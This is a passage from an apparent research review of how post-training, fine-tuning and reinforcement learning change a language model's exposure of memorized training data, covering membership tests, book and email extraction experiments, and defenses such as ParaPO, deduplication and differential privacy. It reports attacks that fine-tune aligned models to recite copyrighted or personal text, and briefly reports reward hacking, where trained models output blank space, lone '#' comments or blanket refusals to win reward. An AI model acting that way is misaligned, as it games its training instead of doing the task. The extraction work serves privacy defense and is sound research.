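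This is why a gain in AUROC is not an amplification factor. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of each true token by 0.6 for members and 0.8 for non-members. A 50-token member passage becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to a comparable non-member passage, which makes the two far easier to tell apart, but its own probability falls by a factor of about ten trillion. Samples can still share more words with the true ending, as Yin and colleagues found, because overlap doesn't require the exact wording.

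The test also differs greatly from ordinary use. The tester supplies half of the text as a prompt and the other half through the reward, so the results don't show what the model would write from an empty prompt, or whether someone without the text could obtain it.

*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) shows how an attacker can turn a membership test into a reconstruction attack by running it on a list of candidates. The test must be extremely accurate, however. If one phone number in a list of a million is real, a test with a false alarm rate of 0.1% will still flag about 1,000 wrong ones.

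### Detecting the prompts used in reinforcement learning

Other membership tests target data used in the reinforcement learning stage. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the usual probability scores barely detect this data. Dai and colleagues put 64 mathematics problems into a GRPO run and held out 64 others. AUROC based on the probability of the written solutions went from 0.491 to 0.494, compared with 0.908 after two passes of supervised fine-tuning. The solutions became less probable for both groups. Accuracy separated the groups slightly, rising from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems and falling from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out problems.

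Researchers have therefore turned to how the model behaves on a prompt. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained model's success rate and probabilities with those of its earlier checkpoint. The method's AUROC for identifying training prompts ranged from 0.713 to 0.835. It was highest for prompts the model was still learning and near chance for those it could already answer every time. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the method caught 7% to 15% of the training prompts.

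Two methods need no earlier checkpoint. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, ask the model for a second, different solution and check whether its pattern of uncertainty stays the same. Their AUROC averaged 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for another. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, sample many answers and measure how alike the closest ones are, on the theory that training makes answers to familiar prompts more uniform. Their AUROC also averaged 0.70, although in half of their tests the members and non-members came from different collections of problems. They also tested the second-solution method on two kinds of logic puzzle, using the same two base models as Tao and colleagues. It averaged 0.50, no better than chance,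 where Tao and colleagues had reported 0.66.

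## Does ordinary supervised fine-tuning have the same effect?

Supervised fine-tuning can also increase the exposure of a model's training data, even without a reward or the model's own outputs. After training on one novelist's books, several models reproduced long passages from other writers' books. The effect depends heavily on the training text. Machine-written stories had a much weaker effect, and training two small models on their own unfiltered samples reduced extraction.

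*The Janus Interface* (2023) describes an attack that fine-tunes GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-7b to recover personal details from their earlier training data, and reports that it worked much better than prompting alone. The same year, Nasr and colleagues found a prompting attack that made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its usual rate. For a 2025 version of that work, they fine-tuned ChatGPT instead. Cooper, a coauthor, recounts that the model then reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles.

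### Books outside the fine-tuning data

The largest experiment of this kind is *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the source of the book coverage measure. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. In the main version, all the training passages came from Haruki Murakami's books, and the test used 51 books by 32 other authors. Coverage averaged 48.5% across the three models. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36%, with no match longer than 26 words.

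Dividing these averages gives 6.6, but that isn't a proper amplification factor, because the lower figure covers only GPT-4o and a larger set of 81 books. Results for single books are more informative. These are for GPT-4o, before and after training on Murakami:

| Book | Coverage | Longest match in one output (words) | Matches over 20 words, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% → 91.9% | 11 → 394 | 249 |
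| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% → 79.2% | 15 → 467 | 485 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% → 43.0% | 12 → 17 | 0 |
| *Beach Read* | 7.2% → 38.0% | 13 → 17 | 0 |

A model would not produce 394 consecutive words of *Coraline* by chance. The eightfold rise in coverage of *The Love Hypothesis* is much harder to interpret, because no match was longer than 17 words. Of 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper counts 24 with coverage between 20% and 51% and no output that matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words.

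Some of the short matches probably come from a change in style. When Liu and colleagues compared books with the fine-tuned models' outputs about unrelated books, coverage still averaged 11.1%. The original GPT-4o scored lower even when writing about the right books, so a model can apparently gain several percentage points just by writing more like a novelist.

Other matches may come from the prompt. The scoring program removes phrases copied from the plot summary, but Cooper points out that a model can reassemble a sentence from scattered words. If a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh, a capable model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without remembering anything. Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a summary shared with the original text and how long the matches were. They also found that 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches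 over 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one in the prompt. Both findings are good evidence that the long matches are memorized, but they provide little evidence about matches of five or six words.

Cooper suggests running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data was collected. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the 48.5% comes from memory. But the long matches are enough to show that supervised fine-tuning can expose pre-training text that the fine-tuning data doesn't contain.

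### Hidden by alignment

OpenAI had already aligned GPT-4o, or trained it to be a helpful and well-behaved assistant, and nobody outside the company can test the model from before that training. Llama 3.1 405B is more useful here because Meta released both versions. Liu and colleagues tested the pre-trained model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after further training on Murakami.

The pre-trained model reached 92.0% coverage, with unbroken covered stretches of up to 2,680 words when many outputs were combined. The aligned model's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning.

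The model could not have learned other authors' sentences from Murakami's books, so most of that text must have remained in its weights after alignment. Two French novels showed the same pattern even though all the fine-tuning was in English, so a general improvement in English literary style is an unlikely explanation. Fine-tuning didn't bring the highest score back to the pre-trained model's level. Alignment may have erased some of the text, or fine-tuning may not have recovered all the text that remained.

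This is a real example of the problem of choosing a reference model. Fine-tuning at least doubled coverage relative to the aligned version, but it may not have raised exposure above that of the pre-trained version, which anyone can download.

Alignment does more than make a model refuse. The original GPT-4o complied with the prompt, writing a passage that followed the plot but in its own words. Where *Coraline* opens by calling the house very old, GPT-4o wrote of "a brooding mansion". A model that habitually writes this way will seldom recite a novel, even if it has memorized one, and fine-tuning on published fiction changes that habit.

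### Human and machine-written training text

The choice of author for the training text hardly matters. When Liu and colleagues replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors in five tests, coverage differed by an average of about 3%. They then trained on two kinds of text that raised no copyright concerns and tested the results on one book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as Murakami's, but a set of 5,736 machine-written stories, the same number of examples as in the Murakami training, worked far less well.

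Liu and colleagues describe the effect of the machine-written stories as minimal, with virtually no long matches. That is accurate for GPT-4o, whose longest match stayed at 18 words while coverage rose from 6.3% to 19.4%. It is less accurate for the other two models, as Cooper notes. Gemini reached 28.2% coverage with one match of 64 words, and DeepSeek reached 20.3% with one of 90 words. Liu and colleagues report full results before fine-tuning only for GPT-4o, so it isn't clear how much of the exposure in Gemini and DeepSeek the stories caused.

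They attribute the difference to overlap with pre-training data. Woolf's novels are almost certainly in that data and the machine-written stories almost certainly aren't, so training on Woolf might help a model retrieve text it stored during pre-training. This is plausible, but the two sets of text also differ in style. Training on Woolf's novels would move an aligned model further from its usual style than training on stories written by a language model. Cooper makes a similar objection, that training on literary prose may make a model better at turning a summary into book-like wording.

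Training on human novels too recent to be in the pre-training data could separate the explanations. If these novels worked as well as Woolf's, overlap with the pre-training data would not be necessary, but the overlap explanation would look much stronger if they did no better than the machine-written stories. So far, the comparison has used only one test book.

### Training on the model's own samples

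The machine-written stories came from a ready-made dataset, so training on them doesn't show what happens when a model trains on its own text. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. They had two Pythia models write text from an empty prompt, then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on its own output, with no filter or reward. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model the first 50 tokens of 40,000 texts from its original training data and counted how many it continued exactly under greedy decoding.

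| Model | Training text tested | Extracted before | Extracted after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Wikipedia, web pages and emails | about 184 | near 0 | about 0.03 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Wikipedia, web pages and emails | about 540 | about 34 | 0.06 |
| Pythia 1B | Code | about 1,900 | about 950 | 0.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Code | about 2,660 | about 1,390 | 0.5 |

These results come from the larger of two learning rates, which control the size of each update. At the smaller rate, extraction fell moderately in the 1B model and hardly changed in the 6.9B model. The paper's abstract reports a drop of over 95%, but that figure matches only the 1B model's results on ordinary text. Exposure didn't rise in any of the four runs, and general ability mostly held steady or improved.

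This doesn't contradict the earlier argument that training on unfiltered samples has no consistent effect, because that argument assumes fresh samples at a temperature of 1. Alemohammad and colleagues sampled at 1.25 and went over the same text 40 times. Learning to imitate samples drawn at 1.25 should flatten the model's probabilities. In the earlier example of a 50-token passage with 90% probability at every step, a temperature of 1.25 lowers the probability of each step to about 85% and that of the whole passage from 0.5% to 0.035%.

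Flattening can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't change which token is most likely, so greedy decoding would still produce the passage. Training must also have changed which token the models ranked first, and ordinary forgetting could do that. Forty passes over a small amount of almost any text might have had the same result. Alemohammad and colleagues compared self-generated text with human text when they measured the abilities of other models, but they report no such comparison for extraction from Pythia. They also don't report extraction after training on samples drawn at a low temperature, which would favor memorized passages instead of making them less likely.

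Pythia also had no alignment to undo. An aligned model that trained on its own chat-style prose would presumably still not reproduce the books it had memorized, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Personal details as cues

Fine-tuning on new text can also expose similar text that the model trained on earlier. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and other models on text with real email addresses inserted once each. They found 177 addresses that could not be extracted soon after the model trained on them but could be extracted later, after it had trained on other people's addresses. When they removed later training text that overlapped with the names in those addresses and repeated the training, only 10 of the 177 became extractable.

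The paper suggests that fine-tuning can expose personal details from pre-training in the same way. Its experiments don't establish this, because the exposed addresses came from earlier in the fine-tuning data, and the researchers had checked that the original models didn't produce them. But the role of names is relevant to the trivia experiment. If an answer about someone called Phillip makes other Phillips easier to recall, training on trivia could expose addresses without any general improvement in memory. Zhang and Mireshghallah could check this by comparing the names in the model's training answers with the names of the people whose addresses it recovered.

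*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026), which Liu and colleagues also cite as evidence of a similar effect, concerns a different problem. It shows that fine-tuning for helpfulness can make an assistant share a user's information in the wrong setting. The information comes from the assistant's prompt, files or saved memory, and Goel and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from recovering training data.

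### What reinforcement learning adds

Both kinds of training can change the habits that keep an aligned model from reciting its training data, which may account for part of the rise in email recall after trivia training. A change in these habits can't explain the rise that Oh and colleagues found, because their OPT models didn't have them. But if their reward shifted the models' style, training on the models' own text may have had roughly the same effect as fine-tuning on Woolf's novels.

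Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and close relatives such as rejection sampling select among the model's own samples. The Pythia results suggest that exposure may well fall without this selection. A reward can favor memorized passages even when nobody supplies any human writing, whereas supervised fine-tuning can favor them only through the choice of training text.

Neither method is always stronger. Reinforcement learning recovered far more facts in the PopQA experiment, but supervised fine-tuning usually did more to recover planted test answers. One possible reason is that the practice problems in the planted-answer tests closely resembled the planted ones. Supervised fine-tuning may depend more on that resemblance, while reinforcement learning could teach a way of searching memory that carries over to other subjects.

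## When does reinforcement or preference training leave exposure unchanged or reduce it?

Exposure tends to fall when a model already reproduces a lot of memorized text and the new reward doesn't favor doing so. Pappu and colleagues, the first to follow memorization through each stage of RLHF, found this pattern in a Python code-completion model, Google's Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. A larger model wrote 6,554 short programs about cryptography as test data. In 1,489 of them, the researchers replaced a file path with an invented one that looked like personal data, for example because it contained someone's name.

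### Memorized text after reinforcement learning

In the first experiment, the model learned the test programs through supervised fine-tuning and was then trained with reinforcement learning on other code. After fine-tuning, it had memorized 319 of the ordinary examples, those without invented paths. After reinforcement learning, it still reproduced 43% to 47% of them, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. By Pappu and colleagues' own count, then, slightly more than half of the memorized examples did not stay memorized, although they write in their abstract that most do.

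This test followed only examples that the model reproduced before reinforcement learning, so it could detect whether the model stopped reproducing them but not whether it started reproducing others. The file-path test avoids this problem because it also includes prompts on which the fine-tuned model had failed.

| KL coefficient | Completions with the memorized path | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 1.0 |
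| 0.5 (strong penalty) | 54.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 46.8% | 0.85 |
| 0.005 (weak penalty) | 12.6% | 0.23 |

Oddly, the strong penalty preserved the file paths but fewer than half of the ordinary examples. The model may have memorized the paths more firmly because each appeared in about 15 programs, but that doesn't explain why the weak penalty removed a larger share of the paths than of the ordinary examples.

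Other experiments also found that memorized text can survive later training. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* describes a diffusion model that learned personal details from the Enron emails and was then trained on Tülu 3's instruction examples. Most of the details remained extractable, though extraction fell more for email addresses than for short strings of digits.

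In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of whether post-training erases earlier data. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training and inserted extra documents, choosing one from each matched pair by coin flip. The control was the developer's own run, which was identical apart from the insertions. Both models then went through the official supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR.

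Before this post-training, seeing a document once raised the log-probability of each of its tokens by an average of 0.0221. Afterwards the effect was 0.0196, or 89% as large. The effect fell to 70% of its original size after supervised fine-tuning, recovered to 90% after DPO, and hardly changed during RLVR. At these averages, one exposure makes a 50-token passage 3.0 times as likely before post-training and 2.7 times as likely after it.

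This is strong evidence that ordinary post-training leaves traces of earlier data largely intact. But both models had the same post-training, so the comparison doesn't show whether a passage's own probability rose or fell. The average also doesn't show how much the effects on individual documents changed. Their correlation before and after post-training was only 0.32.

### Why a weak KL penalty can have opposite effects

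The KL penalty limits how much training changes a model, but the reward mostly determines the direction of the change. Pappu and colleagues started with a model that had just been trained on the test programs, so its exposure was unusually high. The reward model had not been trained on those programs and did not particularly favor the invented paths. Once the penalty was weak enough to let the model change, it mostly became less likely to produce them.

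Zhang and Mireshghallah started from assistants that recalled few email addresses, and rewarded them for recalling facts. With no penalty at all, exposure rose.

The reweighting formula gives both outcomes. Suppose that memorized text is rare and earns either 0.1 less or 0.1 more reward than everything else. The ideal amplification factors, exp(−0.1/β) and exp(0.1/β), are then:

| KL coefficient β | Memorized text earns 0.1 less | Memorized text earns 0.1 more |
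|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 0.005 | 0.000000002 | 490 million |

Real training stops long before reaching the values in the last row. But a weak penalty still magnifies any preference in the reward, so a developer can't predict from the coefficient alone whether exposure will rise or fall.

### Exposure of the post-training data itself

Pappu and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning exposes the data used to train the reward model. When they fine-tuned the model directly on the test programs, it memorized 17.6% of the ordinary examples. When they instead used the programs to train only the reward model, and used the programs' prompts for reinforcement learning, it memorized 0.9%. For the invented file paths, the rates were 50% with direct fine-tuning and 0% with reinforcement learning.

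A reward is a single number for each answer, so it carries very little information about the text that the reward model trained on. It can reinforce an invented path only if the model writes that path first. In one run, the researchers found no clear case of memorization even though the reward model had trained only on the file-path examples and the KL penalty was weak. In another run with a weak penalty, the model learned to write nothing but "#", which starts a comment in Python. The reward model had learned to score all the ordinary examples highly, and 40% to 50% of the lines in those examples were comments.

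Pre-training text doesn't have the same protection, because the model has already stored some of it and may write it without help.

The model also rarely memorized prompts. After 70 passes through the data, it had memorized fewer than 0.5% of them, even with the weak penalty. The rate stayed below 1% for a larger model, Gemini Pro.

Preference training exposed much more. Pappu and colleagues trained two Gemma models with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO. The smaller model memorized 18.2% of the ordinary examples and the larger one 19.5%. This makes sense because IPO trains directly on the preferred text, as supervised fine-tuning does. But that text came from the dataset, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the model had written the preferred answers itself.

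The comparison with the 0.9% figure is also imperfect because the IPO experiment used different models, and its control, the original Gemma, had no extra training on this task. Some of the 18% to 20% could therefore come from better guessing. The two IPO models reproduced 0.6% of the file paths, far below the 50% for direct fine-tuning of Gemini Nano-1, and it isn't clear why.

In reinforcement learning, the model's answers are training data too, and a model can memorize its own mistakes. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, collected false statements from the reasoning in answers that were rewarded for a correct conclusion, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether six open models had learned them. Recall rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements from questions outside the training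 set. The models memorized statements they had retracted later in the same answer just as well as the others, and adding a KL penalty made little difference.

Training might strengthen a true private detail in the same way if it appeared in a rewarded answer, but Atmakuru and Goyal didn't test this. Picking a statement from four options is also much easier than producing it unprompted.

### Recovering post-training data from open models

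Barbero and colleagues found more exposure of post-training data than Pappu and colleagues' low rates would suggest. They gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and the model wrote both a question and an answer. They then searched the supervised fine-tuning data for the closest match to each output.

The model had memorized almost nothing by the usual standard for near-copies, but Barbero and colleagues found at least ten times as many matches when they compared meanings, using a network that turns each text into a list of numbers. One pair scored 0.99 for meaning and 0.70 for spelling because the arithmetic problem and worked solution were the same but most of the multiple-choice options differed.

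This is a reasonable measure for a company that wants to protect the value of its training examples. Barbero and colleagues used the extracted material to train another model, which did about as well as the original on most tests. That result doesn't prove memorization, since newly generated text can also be useful for training. For a phone number or a novel, the exact text matters more than the meaning.

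Barbero and colleagues studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public questions with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model reproduced some of the questions word for word. Many questions were also more probable than under the base model, with some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers found this surprising because PPO doesn't directly train a model to write its prompts, and they left the cause open.

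One possible cause is that the model learned to write mathematics questions in general, which would make unseen questions more probable too. Another is that the pre-training data of the base model, from the Qwen 2.5 family, may have included some of the questions, in which case reinforcement learning would have increased the exposure of pre-training data. Measuring the same change on similar questions from outside the training set would test the first explanation.

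Barbero and colleagues therefore show that the exposure of supervised fine-tuning data is easy to underestimate. They also show that models sometimes copy reinforcement learning prompts exactly, but they don't give a rate to compare with Pappu and colleagues' figure of under 0.5%.

### Ordinary post-training usually reduces copying

In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) measured how much Llama 3.1 8B copied pre-training text before and after the Tülu 3 recipe turned it into an assistant. For web text, they gave the model 64 tokens and counted it as copying if its continuation matched more than half of the next 32 in the right order. They tested books similarly. For creative writing, they measured the share of 11-word sequences that also appear in the Pile, a large public corpus. They also asked for the openings of well-known books and poems, since people sometimes want an exact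 quotation.

| Stage | Web text (%) | Books (%) | Creative writing (%) | Requested quotations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 33.4 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 22.1 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| After DPO and reinforcement learning | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the drop in copied web text and books. The last stage combines DPO with reinforcement learning, so the separate effect of reinforcement learning is unknown. Together, they multiplied the amount of copying by 0.90 for web text and 0.58 for creative writing.

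The model did not quote less when asked to, which suggests that post-training mainly changed when it recites and left much of the text in its weights. Further fine-tuning has also recovered books from aligned models, which supports this interpretation.

### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

Chen and colleagues then developed Paraphrase Preference Optimization (ParaPO) to reduce copying deliberately. They gave the model the openings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most accurately. Another model paraphrased each passage. DPO then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase, by minimizing

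loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(paraphrase) / p₀(paraphrase)) − ln(p(original) / p₀(original))])

where p₀ is the probability under the starting model and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original. Because the two passages mean nearly the same thing, the model can't do well just by preferring one subject over another.

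ParaPO reduced the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B's reproduction of books from 15.6% to 1.6%, although it had not trained on those passages, and its reproduction of web text from 33.4% to 21.6%. When Chen and colleagues used random passages instead of memorized ones, book reproduction fell only to 12.6%, so using memorized passages as the rejected examples evidently matters. Fine-tuning the model on the paraphrases alone had a similarly small effect, reducing book reproduction to 11.8%. Methods for "unlearning" the book collection cut book copying almost to zero but barely affected copying in creative writing.

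The drawback was that wanted quotation fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. Llama's score on grade-school mathematics also fell, from 58.0% to 53.5%, though Qwen2.5 7B's rose slightly.

To keep quotations available, Chen and colleagues trained another version with a switch in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. When the switch allowed copying, training favored the original passage, and when it didn't, training favored the paraphrase. They also mixed in ordinary preference data. These are the results for Tülu 3 8B:

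| Version | Web text (%) | Creative writing (%) | Requested quotations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| ParaPO | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| With switch, copying allowed | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 |
| With switch, copying discouraged | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |

The switch is useful, but it shows that the memorized text is still in the model. Anyone who can change the system prompt can get the quotations back, and anyone with the weights could fine-tune the model to ignore the switch. Chen and colleagues tested the models only after ParaPO, without further training. They also used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more.

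### Penalizing recitation

Other proposed defenses also try to train models not to copy. Among the defenses discussed here, researchers seem to have tested only ordinary post-training against later fine-tuning, and it failed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised book coverage to between 2.5 and more than 15 times that of the aligned GPT-4o, although many of the matches were short.

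Oh and colleagues suggest reversing the labels in their attack, so that training favors the texts that look least like training data. They didn't test this, and it would backfire if general drift caused the original rise. But they point out that a developer has the real training data, so the developer doesn't need to rely on a doubtful score. The developer can check each output for copying and penalize it directly.

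Kassem (2023), in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, used PPO to train three GPT-Neo models to reproduce less of their pre-training data. Each model continued passages from that data and received a higher reward the less its continuation resembled the real one. After training, the similarity score on 1,500 held-out passages was between 17 and 29 out of 100. By comparison, in one of Kassem's examples, a sentence with one word changed scores about 85.

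The method can replace a private fact with a false one. In one example, the training text gives a woman's address as 187 Bob Street, and the method aims to make the model write 12 Red Street instead. Her address is safer, but the model now makes a false statement about her. Kassem also found that models could earn reward by writing blank space or repeating words. A KL penalty and a reward for fluency helped limit this.

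*CopyShield* (2026) reports a more extreme failure of the same kind. It used GRPO to penalize copying and gave refusals the full reward, and the model learned to refuse within about 100 steps. None of 200 test outputs leaked much copyrighted text, but 78% of the model's outputs were degenerate. If that rate applied to the 200 outputs, only about 44 were usable, and zero leaks in 44 is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 7%.

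### Removing duplicates

Developers can also reduce memorization by removing repeated text from the data before training. Banaei and colleagues inserted research papers into training data between 1 and 32 times, and found that the average increase in log-probability grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. One copy makes a 50-token passage about 3.2 times as likely, 8 copies about 2,900 times, and 32 copies about 6 quadrillion times.

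Removing duplicates from the training data should help a great deal with boilerplate, which makes up much of the text that models copy unprompted. It can't prevent all memorization, because models can still memorize text that appears only once. It also misses text that recurs in slightly different forms, such as a passage that many web pages quote.

Later fine-tuning can't bring out text that the model never memorized, so this protection should be more durable than training a model not to recite, though that is still worth testing. Across nearly all of their documents, Banaei and colleagues could identify 7.3% as training data before post-training and 9.1% after, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Documents with several copies accounted for the increase.

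### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. During training, the developer caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. For two datasets that differ by one example, the guarantee is

P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

where a smaller ε gives stronger protection and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 1, one example can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. If the same phone number appears in ten examples, the limit becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so private training works much better after duplicates have been removed.

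The guarantee also covers any later fine-tuning that doesn't use the private data again, because further processing of a model can't add information about data it doesn't use. No other defense here offers comparable protection against an attacker who can retrain the model.

*VaultGemma* (2025) introduced the largest open model yet trained with differential privacy from the start. Tests found no memorization, exact or approximate, but the model is less capable than similar models trained without differential privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the accuracy of factual statements in text the models generate. VaultGemma 1B scored 43.2% on topics in AI and 39.5% on science, while Gemma 3 1B scored 51.9% and 50.4%. On science, VaultGemma barely beat a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The Gemma models may differ in other ways, so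 differential privacy might not account for the whole gap.

### Testing before release

Some developers test their models for extraction. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google prompted its models with 50 tokens of training text and checked whether the output matched the next 50. It found roughly 24 times as much approximate memorization as exact memorization, so a test for exact copies alone would have missed nearly all the memorized text. Google found no personal information in the memorized outputs.

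Tests like this cover only one way of prompting a model. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, also tested models with ordinary sentences as the prompt and with no prompt. Their main measure of copying was 4 to 57 times higher with training text as the prompt than with ordinary sentences. But with no prompt, models copied about as much as they did when prompted with training text, or more, in three of four combinations of model and corpus. OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 0.025 with no prompt and 0.009 with training text. Most of the unprompted copying was of licenses, code and templates, so a developer needs to look at what the model copies as well as how much.

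For personal details, a release test also needs decoys that are about as easy to guess as the real details.

A good result on an extraction test applies only to the model that was tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled more than twice as many email addresses after training on trivia, which a test before its release could not have detected. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights could fine-tune one copy on harmless facts and another on old novels, then repeat the extraction tests on both. This would take very little compute compared with pre-training, although it can't cover every kind of fine-tuning that users might try.
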